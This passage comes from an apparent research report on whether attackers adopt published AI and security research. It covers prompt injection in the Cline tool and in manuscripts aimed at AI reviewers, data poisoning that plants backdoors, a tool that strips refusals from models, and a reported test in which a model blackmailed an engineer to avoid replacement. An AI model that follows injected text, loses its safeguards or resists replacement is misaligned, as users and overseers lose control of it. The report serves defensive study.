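Khan tried to reach Cline privately for more than five weeks before he published. Another researcher raised the problem in Cline's Discord server. Cline fixed the flaw only after the article appeared, and later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable". If Cline had fixed the flaw after his first report, the attacker could not have exploited it on 28 January.

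Disclosure probably also prevented a more serious attack. According to Rizwan, Cline successfully replaced the tokens for the two online stores that distribute its main product, an extension for code editors. The anonymous emailer claimed to have one of those tokens as well. Without the article, an attacker might have been able to send an unauthorised update to far more people than the command-line program reached.

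Publishing the article carried some risk, since anyone who read it in the first half hour could have tried the attack. But the known attacker learned from the test repository, which Khan could have kept private without making the flaw any harder for Cline to fix. The case therefore supports keeping unfinished tests private much more than it supports withholding finished research. It also shows that a researcher can follow the usual practice of reporting a flaw privately first and still accidentally give an attacker a working example.

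### Hidden instructions in academic manuscripts

In July 2025, the press reported that scientists had hidden instructions in their manuscripts telling AI reviewers to write positive reviews. Some journals and conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, but a reviewer who pasted such a manuscript into a chatbot might get a positive review without knowing why. Unit 42 lists these manuscripts among the real-world cases, mostly minor, that came before its own findings.

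The targets were real, and the method was the same as in published attacks on AI products. Scientists read papers as part of their job, so they are more likely than most attackers to have learned about prompt injection from one. But the trick requires only a sentence in white text on a white background, and other people with something to gain from an AI system's judgement have used it. Job applicants have hidden requests to be hired in their CVs, and Khodayari and colleagues found 502 injections on ordinary websites that demanded positive reviews. Because the scientists could have learned the trick elsewhere, the manuscripts are weak evidence that attackers take techniques from published research.

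Unlike most attackers, these attackers put their names on the document, so someone could easily ask them where they got the idea.

### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, the press reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign of data poisoning, which means planting harmful or misleading material where an AI company will collect it and train a model on it. The reports said that the campaign cited Anthropic's research, presumably an October 2025 study in which Anthropic and its partners found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden fault in models of several sizes.

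If the reports are accurate, this is a traced use, because the campaigners' own statement ties the campaign to a publication by an AI developer. Unlike in the Cline case, the research seems to have encouraged the campaigners rather than given them a text or tool to use. The finding that a small number of documents could be enough to affect a model trained on much of the internet is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because it would give people a reason to try something they might have assumed was impossible.

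The campaigners may have already decided what to do and cited Anthropic because a finding from a leading AI company would make their campaign look credible to potential recruits. Website owners were trying to feed rubbish to AI systems well before the study came out, so neither the motive nor the general idea was new. The research may have persuaded more people to join in, but that would be hard to establish without asking them.

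It would also be hard to find out whether the campaign has damaged any models. Poisoned text can look like an ordinary page and contain no instructions, so the phrase searches that Google and Khodayari and colleagues used would miss it. AI companies can inspect their own training data, but outsiders usually can't.

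## Do attackers take up research more readily when it comes as working code?

The person who attacked Cline copied a researcher's test and may also have used the researcher's software. The espionage group GTG-1002 relied mostly on open-source tools. Both cases fit a common idea in computer security that attackers adopt tools rather than papers. If that is right, attackers mostly take up a research finding once somebody has turned it into a program they can run.

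There are too few AI cases to test this idea well, but the record of ordinary software flaws is much longer. A disclosed flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue. Researchers can check whether anyone has published exploit code, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and security companies run sensors around the world that record attempts to exploit it. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of flaws that have public code with thousands that don't.

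### How many flaws attackers use

For most of the flaws in the catalogue, nobody publishes exploit code. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploit code for 3,164. About 4.1% of flaws had it within a year of disclosure. When code did appear, the median delay was two days, although a few late arrivals raised the average to 91 days.

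Attackers ignore most flaws too. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) found that attackers used 921 of the 25,159 flaws it examined, or 3.7%, within a year of publication. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) covered a longer period and found attempts against 12,243 of 192,035 flaws, or 6.4%.

The 2023 figure includes failed attempts and tests run by researchers and companies, though Jacobs and colleagues doubt that the tests made up a large share of the activity. It also leaves out some attacks, because most sensors look for known patterns and miss an attack if nobody has written a pattern for it.

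Recent counts of confirmed exploitation are lower. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of those that attackers have used in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4 for every 100 flaws published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7 in late 2023. The number on the list grew by 10% over the previous six months, but the number of published flaws grew by 45%. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so some of the gap may close.

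Exploit code has become very common. *VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report Separates Real-World Exploitation Activity from Theoretical Vulnerability Risk* (Bettini, 2026) reports more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025. By VulnCheck's count, attackers had used about 420 of that year's flaws. Even if all 420 had exploit code, attackers would have used only about one in 25 of the flaws that had it.

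Bettini attributes much of the growth in exploit code to programs written by AI, some of which don't work. Writing an exploit used to take an expert several days, so its existence was evidence that somebody thought the flaw was worth the effort. It is much weaker evidence now that anyone can ask a chatbot for one.

### How exploit code changes the odds

In the 2019 data, attackers used 16.5% of the flaws that had a published proof of concept, compared with about 2.4% of those without one. They used 37.1% of the flaws that had an attack built into a hacking framework. The best known framework is Metasploit, a free program whose users choose an attack from a list and aim it at a target. Attackers therefore used a larger share of the flaws that had more finished code, as we would expect if attackers adopt tools.

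According to the 2023 paper, sensors recorded attempts in December 2022 against 60.5% of the flaws that had a Metasploit module, but those flaws made up only 14.9% of the ones under attack that month. A Metasploit module is therefore a strong sign that attackers will use a flaw, but they also target many flaws that don't have one.

Flaws with public exploit code are also attacked more often. The research firm Cyentia found in *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* that these flaws had nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity as those without it, across six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an intruder run programs on a distant computer, there was nearly 30 times as much activity.

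### Does the code cause the attacks?

These comparisons don't show that publishing code leads to attacks, because the flaws that interest attackers also interest the people who publish code. A flaw in Windows affects many computers, which makes it valuable to criminals and good for a researcher's reputation. Attackers would probably use it more than an obscure flaw even if nobody published anything.

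In 2019, Jacobs and colleagues partly accounted for the software's popularity by controlling for its maker, the kind of flaw and the number of references to the flaw in the catalogue. Flaws with a published proof of concept still had about 4.5 times the odds of being exploited, and flaws with an attack built into a framework had about 7.4 times the odds. For comparison, a flaw in a Microsoft product had about 11 times the odds of an otherwise similar flaw. The software's popularity therefore seems to explain only part of the link between published code and attacks.

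Their method could not adjust for unmeasured factors such as how easy each flaw is to exploit, and an easy flaw will attract both published code and attacks. Their figures also don't show whether the code or the attacks came first. Researchers sometimes publish code because attacks have already begun and defenders want to test whether their systems are safe.

The security firm Mandiant studied flaws disclosed in 2023 and found no consistent relationship between when an exploit was released and when attackers used it, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. As far as Mandiant knew, attackers hadn't used 72% of the flaws that had public code. In one of Mandiant's two contrasting examples, attackers exploited a flaw in a WordPress payments plugin soon after code came out because doing so was simple. In the other, a flaw in Fortinet's security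 software got immediate attention and public exploits, but attackers took much longer to use it, probably because they had to defeat several layers of protection. Code may not help much if attackers still have to solve a hard problem to make it work on a real target.

Researchers can better judge whether publication causes attacks by comparing attacks on the same flaw before and after information about it becomes public. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a study by Bilge and Dumitras, who searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before they were disclosed, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

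The most likely explanation for this rise is that a small group had kept the attack to itself and disclosure gave it to everyone else. The software's popularity can't explain the rise, because the software was the same before and after. This is good evidence that publication can give attacks to people who wouldn't otherwise have had them. But 18 flaws is a small sample, "as much as" describes the most extreme case, and we can't tell from the rise how much was due to the code and how much to the news.

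Two Cyentia studies compare exploit code released before the software's maker had issued a patch with exploit code released afterwards. When the code came before the patch, attacks were detected earlier, by an average of 47 days in the first study and 98 in the second. Cyentia's *I Once Called Vuln Researchers NVPs; Are They MVPs Instead?* offers two explanations for the 47 days. Early code may help attackers start sooner, or it may help defenders write the patterns their sensors need to detect attacks that were already happening.

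In the second study, defenders took longer to produce detection patterns when exploit code came out before the patch, because the usual private coordination between researchers and companies works faster. This is some evidence that early code does not help defenders see attacks sooner, which makes it more likely that the code did help attackers. It remains possible that people tend to release code early for flaws already under attack.

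*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines what happened when the number of published software flaws jumped for a reason that had little to do with what attackers wanted. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a few large companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding such flaws. The companies then began to disclose many more flaws than before.

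The number of the Glasswing companies' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to 26 large companies that didn't have the model, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. The number that attackers exploited within three months of publication stayed at about 6.5 a month. The scoring system that Jacobs and colleagues helped create rated the additional flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones, so they were not obviously less useful to attackers.

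Mosk suggests that attackers have limited time and pick the most rewarding of the available flaws. However, the monthly counts are too small to rule out a moderate increase in attacks on these companies, though they do rule out a doubling. Attackers may also exploit the extra flaws later.

If attackers do have limited time, the two sets of findings are consistent. Public code could strongly influence which flaws they use but have much less effect on how many attacks they carry out. An attacker who finds working code for attacking one program will use it and leave another program alone. That still harms the people who run the first program, but the total number of attacks would hardly change.

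Some criminals exploit flaws before exploit code is public. Bettini reports that more than half of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware first became known because attackers were already using them. In January 2026, about a third of the ransomware-linked flaws still had no public or commercial exploit.

### Which groups use open-source hacking tools

Besides exploit code, which takes advantage of one flaw, security researchers release general-purpose tools, such as programs that steal passwords from a computer's memory or hide malicious code inside a legitimate process. Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) summarises the long argument about releasing these tools. Critics say free tools save attackers the trouble of developing their own. Supporters say the tools help newcomers learn and let companies test their defences.

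Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security firm Intezer, complained in *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020) that both sides were arguing with very little evidence. He set out to map which attackers used which tools. According to Information Security Buzz (2020), he gathered data on 129 open-source tools and searched for them in malware samples and security companies' reports. The users ranged from unsophisticated malware gangs to elite financial criminals and state-backed groups.

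Litvak found some of these links by matching code. Attackers often build a public library, a collection of reusable code, into their own larger programs, where an investigator might not notice it. He wrote software that compiled dozens of libraries into every pattern of machine code they could produce, then searched Intezer's malware database for those patterns. Intezer used this method to find many samples from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, that antivirus programs had almost entirely missed (The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*). The samples contained MemoryModule, a public library.

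This is traced use, and the evidence is stronger than almost anything in the AI record because identical machine code rarely arises by accident. It shows that even state-backed groups take free code when it suits them, but not that they needed it. Lazarus has programmers who could have written a similar library, which would have made its malware harder to recognise.

According to the news site ZDNet's coverage of Litvak's research, attackers had rarely adopted tools that took a deeper understanding to use, even when the tools were obviously powerful. This matters for the roadmap concern because, if attackers avoid complicated programs, they are even less likely to work through a paper that comes with no program.

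Criminals who can't use difficult research directly can sometimes buy it in an easier form. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), a study of a Russian criminal market, found that sellers offered exploits singly and in kits of several. New exploits seemed to be sold singly first, and kit makers may then have chosen the most reliable ones. A buyer of such a kit wouldn't know who discovered the flaws.

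State-backed groups also save effort where they can. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) examined their past campaigns and found that most groups preferred flaws that were already public.

### What ransomware gangs told each other

Leaks from two ransomware gangs show criminals discussing their methods with colleagues rather than with customers or strangers on a forum. In August 2021, an unhappy associate of the Conti gang leaked its training manuals. In February 2022, after Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, somebody leaked tens of thousands of the gang's internal messages.

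The gang relied heavily on public tools and known flaws. One of its tools was Mimikatz, which a French programmer wrote to convince Microsoft that Windows was storing passwords insecurely. It started as a proof of concept and became one of the most widely used programs in computer crime.

The manuals also covered a Windows flaw called PrintNightmare. Researchers at the Chinese company Sangfor had published exploit code for it in late June 2021, believing that Microsoft had already fixed the problem. They soon took the code down, but others had copied it. The flaw was in Conti's manuals about five weeks later, but several versions of the code were circulating by then, so we can't tell from the timing whose version the gang had. As in the Cline case, though, researchers who wanted to behave responsibly published working code before the fix was complete.

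Conti's developers sometimes took on harder research. The security company Eclypsium reported that they had been working on attacks against the Management Engine, a small separate computer built into Intel's chips. Academics and security firms had been publishing research on it for years. The messages describe only a prototype, but they show that a rich gang can pay people to work on difficult technical problems. Such a team is probably in the "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who can apply research but not originate it.

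In February 2025, somebody leaked about 200,000 messages from another gang, Black Basta. VulnCheck counted 62 catalogued flaws in the messages, most of which attackers were known to have used. Members sometimes discussed a new flaw within days of its publication. They followed security news closely and looked for something they could use immediately, as the figures on exploit code would suggest.

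### Attacks that stayed in the laboratory

Publishing working code for an attack doesn't guarantee that attackers will use it. In 2014, academics showed that repeatedly reading one row of a computer's memory could change the data in neighbouring rows. The next year, Google researchers used this effect, called Rowhammer, to take control of a computer. Other researchers have since published many improvements, often with code. In 2021, a team led by ETH Zurich released Blacksmith, a program that searches for ways to trigger the effect on modern memory chips.

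Criminals have shown little interest in Rowhammer, which Hughes and colleagues treat as a typical laboratory attack. The free code saves attackers the work of writing a program, but the attack still depends on the particular memory chips in the target, can take a long time and usually requires the attacker to be running a program on the machine already. An attacker who can do that will usually have an easier way to take control.

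*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, first released by Apruzzese and colleagues in 2022, made a similar argument about attacks on machine learning. A gradient measures how a model's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly. Academics had written thousands of papers that used gradients to find tiny changes that fool a model. For example, a pattern spread across a whole photograph, too faint for people to see, can make a model mistake a panda for a gibbon. Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers don't need such methods because simple tricks work.

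They supported this with three case studies. The first examined how a large social network defends itself against abuse, with machine learning as only one of several layers. The second examined a competition to fool malware and phishing detectors. The third examined phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector. The people behind the pages used tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, which anyone with an image editor could do.

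These case studies are good evidence about the attackers that companies noticed, but weaker evidence about attackers in general, since a company might never notice someone who used a subtle method successfully. Still, evidence from jailbreak communities and criminal forums has mostly agreed with Apruzzese and colleagues. Chatbot users have favoured cover stories over strings of optimised gibberish.

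Attackers need to know much less to use published attacks than they did before 2022. A published attack on an image classifier was mostly mathematics, which a criminal would have had to turn into a program. An attack on a chatbot may be a paragraph of English that the reader can paste in, so the paper already contains something close to a tool.

Some tools also automate calculations that few attackers would do themselves. The clearest example is Heretic, a program that strips refusals from open-weight models. It works on the model's internal activity, but its users don't have to understand the research behind it. The number of new uncensored models jumped when Heretic came out, long after the paper describing its method was published. This supports the idea that people adopt tools more readily than papers, although most makers of uncensored models aren't known to be criminals.

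AI may also help attackers get a working tool sooner. An attacker who can't program can now ask a model to write an exploit from a description, and systems such as exploit_agent already produce attacks by examining security updates. The time saved is uncertain because some AI-written exploits don't work, and a bad program can waste more of an attacker's time than no program. As models improve, though, the absence of published code for a paper will be less reassuring.

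### AI hacking tools in real attacks

Security researchers and hobbyists have released several programs that use language models to find and exploit weaknesses. There is good evidence that one of them, Hexstrike, has been used in a real attack. It lets a chatbot operate a large collection of existing security tools. In September 2025, shortly after its release, the security firm Check Point reported that forum members were claiming to have used it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix's networking products. Criminals on forums often exaggerate, so these claims were better evidence of interest than of use. Google's investigators have since caught a suspected Chinese group using Hexstrike against real organisations.

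In early 2026, the security company Team Cymru linked a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI, to a campaign against Fortinet firewalls after finding the tool running on a server the attackers had used. This is fairly strong evidence connecting the attackers to the tool, but it doesn't show how much of the campaign the tool carried out.

PentestGPT would be a better test of whether attackers use academic work, because university researchers released it with a paper in 2023. Public evidence linking it to a real attack is lacking. An attacker choosing a tool today would probably prefer a newer one, since models are now much better and later tools can run much more of an attack without help.

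Attackers quickly adopted some of these tools. Forum members were discussing Hexstrike within weeks of its release. However, Hexstrike and similar tools mostly connect a model to existing hacking programs. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, now includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker used publicly available tools. A skilled attacker could have used such programs without AI. The AI mainly saves time or lets a less experienced person attempt more.

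These tools attack ordinary computer systems, not model safeguards, so they show only how attackers respond to finished programs. A paper on attacking safeguards might spread the same way if it came with equally convenient software, but only if attackers wanted to do what the software does.

### The PromptLock mistake

Investigators can also mistake research for crime. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. As it ran, the program used an open-weight model from OpenAI to write malicious scripts that could search, copy and encrypt a victim's files. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files to check them with many antivirus programs.

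ESET said it had not seen PromptLock used in an attack, and that the malware looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work. Many news stories nevertheless presented it as a new criminal weapon. It turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University had built for a paper on how ransomware might use AI. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal themselves during testing.

PromptLock was researchers' own work and no criminal was involved, but for a few days it looked like evidence that criminals had adopted an idea from research. A count of malware samples resembling published research would have included it as a perfect match. Jacobs and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale because their sensors couldn't distinguish a researcher's test from a criminal's attack. A sample is much better evidence of malicious use when there is also a victim.

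Criminals could have learned about AI-powered ransomware from news coverage of PromptLock, even though no criminal had been involved. A headline about the first such ransomware would reach far more forum members than a university paper would.

### Deepfake forums

People who make sexual deepfakes have used academic research much more openly. Deepfakes are images or videos that put a real person's face on someone else's body. The practice became widely known in late 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. He told the magazine Motherboard that he made them with open-source machine-learning software.

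Others turned the method into free programs such as DeepFaceLab and wrote guides for people with no training in machine learning. Much of the discussion moved to MrDeepFakes, which became the best-known website for this material and closed in May 2025. Researchers who studied the community report that members used academic models and code. Most of the women in these videos never agreed to appear in them, so this is a documented case of people using research to do serious harm.

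The deepfake makers seem to have had more reason to follow research than most forum criminals. Academics who work on replacing faces in video are trying to solve the same technical problem, and each improvement makes the forum members' deepfakes more convincing. A fraudster who wants a phishing email has no such reason to read about jailbreaks, because an ordinary chatbot or an uncensored model will write one.

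Some members of the deepfake forums can evidently understand academic work, and they write guides for the rest. This weakens one reassuring explanation for the lack of attack papers elsewhere, that harmful communities can't understand the research. But these forums borrowed methods for making images, not for defeating safeguards, and mostly as code.

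## Have evaluation reports or system cards turned up in any known case?

Deepfake makers borrowed methods, but evaluation reports and system cards seldom contain methods. A malicious reader would instead have to act on a result, by switching to the most capable model, avoiding one with strong safeguards, or attempting something they had thought they couldn't do.

No attacker is known to have done any of these things because of an evaluation report or system card. How much this means depends on where people have looked. Google's investigators have caught attackers pasting software documentation into Gemini, so they could also have caught one asking it to explain a system card, but no such request is known. The two large studies of criminal forums mention no posts that cite these documents. Searches of the web for hidden instructions don't help, because they find the text somebody planted on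 a page but can't show what that person had read.

Using a published result is also harder to detect than copying a published method. Someone who chose a model after reading its system card would type the same requests as someone who chose it on a friend's recommendation. To tell them apart, an investigator would need direct evidence that the person had read the system card, such as a quoted test score, a pasted test question or a copy of the card on a seized computer.

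### Violent plots

Police investigating a violent crime can search the offender's phone, computer and notebooks, so they may learn far more about what the person read than an AI company can from its chat logs.

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone without identifying himself, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called this use of AI a "game changer". OpenAI said ChatGPT had provided information already available on the internet, and that its responses had included warnings against illegal activity.

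None of the questions that McMahill listed suggests that Livelsberger had read about AI safety testing. He wouldn't have needed an evaluation report to know that ChatGPT answers questions, since hundreds of millions of people were using it by then. But McMahill spoke only six days after the explosion, when police still had a laptop, a phone and a watch to examine, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025). So although the briefing is good evidence of what Livelsberger asked ChatGPT, it reveals little about what else he had read.

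On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. In January, he had used an AI chat application to research powerful explosions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Daniel Park, whom prosecutors charged with sending him explosive ingredients, visited him three days after that research. The department doesn't name the application or mention any publication about AI.

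The evidence in the case included a recipe that an FBI official compared to the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). Writers have been describing that bombing for thirty years, so the recipe could have come from many places without any involvement of AI. However, the department's press release summarises an affidavit, which contains what prosecutors need for an arrest and much less than everything Bartkus read.

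A case from 2026 is more closely connected to AI safety. On 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Soon afterwards, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, at the company's headquarters. The charges against him are allegations, and his lawyer said he was having a mental health crisis.

In an FBI affidavit in *Criminal Complaint*, Villalobos (2026) describes a three-part document that Moreno-Gama was carrying and had apparently written. The document discussed the danger of human extinction from AI, claimed responsibility for attacking Altman, and listed the names and addresses of other people who run or fund AI companies. The affidavit doesn't mention an evaluation report or Moreno-Gama using AI to plan anything, but Villalobos notes that it leaves out facts that weren't needed to justify the arrest.

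In a January interview with Longview Investigations, Moreno-Gama said that "the arguments of people like Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark, Connor Leahy" had drawn him in. All three have warned publicly that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Moreno-Gama had come across Eliezer Yudkowsky through online videos. *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* (Ticong, 2026) quotes a blog post in which he claimed that AI systems had "already shown themselves to be unaligned" with their creators' interests.

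He may have had published safety tests in mind. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a fictional scenario in which the model often threatened to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. News outlets reported the finding widely. But the passage that Ticong quotes gives no source, and someone who followed AI safety advocates online would have heard about such tests without reading a system card.

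If Moreno-Gama had read an evaluation report or system card, the case would support the worry that alarming findings can push a frightened reader towards violence, which applies at least as much to videos, books and news stories. It would not support the roadmap concern, because people were making Molotov cocktails long before AI research existed, and he apparently wanted to stop AI, not misuse it. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, condemned the attack. It said that Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server in about two years and had no other involvement with the group, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026).

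These three cases are a small sample of the violent crimes in which AI has come up. In two of them, Livelsberger and Bartkus used AI to get information, so an evaluation report could have led them to a suitable model, but both asked the kind of question people ask whichever chatbot they already have.

### Accounts closed for biological and chemical requests

An evaluation report is most likely to interest a malicious reader if it shows that a model can help with something few people know how to do. Developers test their models' knowledge of biology and chemistry for this reason, and they ban people who ask for dangerous help in these subjects.

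Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers biology and conventional weapons as well as hacking. Five of its case studies concern researchers who used Claude for advanced biological work that might have aided weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned their accounts. Researchers read scientific literature as part of their job, so they had less need than most people to learn what was possible from an AI company's test results.

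The five cases are also a tiny, hand-picked group. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million accounts banned between January and June 2026 for violations of every kind, including use from countries where Claude isn't available. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the banned users had asked about weapons, let alone what they had read beforehand.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into OpenAI's users. From the summer of 2025, hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI's employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't tell the authorities, and the law didn't require it to.

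According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), the newspaper published its findings on 25 July 2026, and such requests surged after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT the previous summer. In its system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI had announced that it was treating the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

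The timing of the surge is very weak evidence that the system card attracted malicious people, because we would expect a surge whether or not they had read the warning. The new model was better, so people had more reason to ask it difficult questions of every kind. OpenAI had also introduced extra monitoring for biological requests along with the stricter classification, so it probably caught a larger share of them.

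Any such effect also appears to have been small. About 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT in August 2025, so several hundred suspicious users amount to roughly one in a million. If the warning had attracted one user in 100,000, there would have been 7,000 of them. However, one capable person would matter more than hundreds of curious ones, and OpenAI won't have caught everyone.

A case in which a banned user had worked from a published test would be better evidence. The WMDP benchmark, which the Center for AI Safety and its partners released in 2024, contains more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Anyone can download it, and an investigator could easily recognise its questions in a user's prompts. But it would be a poor guide for an attacker, because its developers removed the most sensitive material and an attack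 takes more knowledge than the correct answers provide.

A ranking of models might be more useful to such a person. In 2025, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and its partners reported that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took their test. They kept the questions private but published the scores. Someone looking for help with a virus could have chosen o3 on that basis. However, the people in the Journal's investigation used the world's most popular chatbot, which most of them would probably have tried first without seeing any ranking. If several had switched to an obscure model soon after it topped a published table, the table would be a much better explanation for their choice.

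It is not known whether any of the banned users had followed a published test. Their prompts might show this, but only the companies have them, and few of these cases will reach a court. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it handles most bans directly with the user and notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

The Decoder also mentions a study that found terrorist groups using every major chatbot and jailbreaking them where necessary. If those groups took their jailbreaks from research, that would be evidence that they used attack papers, but not that they used evaluation reports, since someone can jailbreak a chatbot without knowing its evaluation scores.

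### The 2022 paper on toxic molecules

In March 2022, Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Urbina worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new medicines. Its software normally avoids toxic compounds, but the researchers made it seek them out for a Swiss conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and some new molecules predicted to be more toxic than known agents.

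The researchers didn't make any of the molecules or publish a list of them. Their paper mainly showed that ordinary drug-discovery software could do this, so it resembles an evaluation report more than an attack paper. In Bostrom's terms, that finding was an idea hazard, while the list would have been a data hazard.

Urbina and his colleagues worried about spreading the idea. They wrote that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to create them again. Urbina told The Verge that they decided to publish because, if they could do it, someone hostile might already be thinking about it. This common argument from independent invention is fairly convincing here, since many companies had similar software and reversing its aim was a simple idea.

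No misuse of the paper is publicly known. That is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a government weapons programme would keep such work secret, and chemical attacks by anyone else are so rare that we would expect none in four years even if the paper had made them somewhat more likely. A better reason to doubt that the paper helped attackers much is that a computer's suggestion is only the first step in making a chemical weapon, and people who can manage the rest already have well-documented agents to choose from. A new molecule might be more useful to someone, most likely a government, trying to evade detection or controls on known chemicals.

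### What al-Qaeda learned from its enemies' warnings

The 1999 al-Qaeda memo is better evidence that a warning can interest a malicious reader, because its writer admitted that one had interested him. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote it on 15 April to Muhammad Atif, the head of the group's military committee. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, found it on one of two computers he bought in Kabul from a seller who claimed they came from Atif's office. Cullison quoted the memo in the Atlantic Monthly in 2004, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces the passage from his article.

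Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda's leaders "only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning that such weapons were simple to produce. The following month, he and Atif started a weapons programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

He was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to lie. His account also matches the roadmap concern, that people who publicly worry about how easy something is may persuade their enemies to try it. But "only became aware" is probably an exaggeration. When al-Qaeda's leaders formalised its structure in the early 1990s, they included a committee for weapons of mass destruction. Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest to the 1995 attack in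 which the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The warnings may have directed al-Qaeda's attention towards germs, but its leaders were already interested in weapons of mass destruction.

It isn't clear which warnings al-Zawahiri meant. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, the American defence secretary. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half its population. Searchers in Afghanistan allegedly found a photograph of him with the bag. If Cohen was the source, the memo shows the effect of a memorable claim by a famous person on television. The closest equivalent in AI would be a chief executive's interview about a dangerous new model. Far more people see such an interview than see the system card published with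 the model.

The book had led al-Zawahiri to articles in *Science*, *The Journal of Immunology* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and to other books on these weapons, and in the memo he asked Atif to find someone who could obtain them. The memo is therefore a written record of a terrorist leader using published work to find more. But he didn't expect reading to be enough, and told Atif that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way".

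The specialist was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist. He visited a European laboratory but reported that he couldn't get a dangerous strain of anthrax, and complained that he had too little money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree. Al-Qaeda had to abandon its laboratory in Kandahar after the American-led invasion in October 2001. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies first thought, but it did not lead to an anthrax attack by al-Qaeda.

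The memo is therefore strong evidence that al-Qaeda was paying attention and had done some reading, but it doesn't show that the group gained a working method. Aum Shinrikyo had much more money and did no better with anthrax. In 1993 it sprayed a harmless vaccine strain from the roof of a Tokyo building.

These failures are only partly reassuring about AI. Al-Zawahiri thought the quickest way to a weapon was to find an expert, and developers' biology tests are meant to show whether a model could do some of an expert's work. From a system card with an alarming result, someone in his position could learn where to find some of the expertise he lacked, which he could not have learned from Cohen's bag of sugar. The model still couldn't supply the anthrax, which Ahmed had failed to obtain, and if its safeguards held, it wouldn't supply the expertise either.

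### Reactions to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 was a good test of whether malicious actors respond to news of a model's abilities. The company said the model could find flaws "in every major operating system and every major web browser", and kept it from the public because of the danger of misuse.

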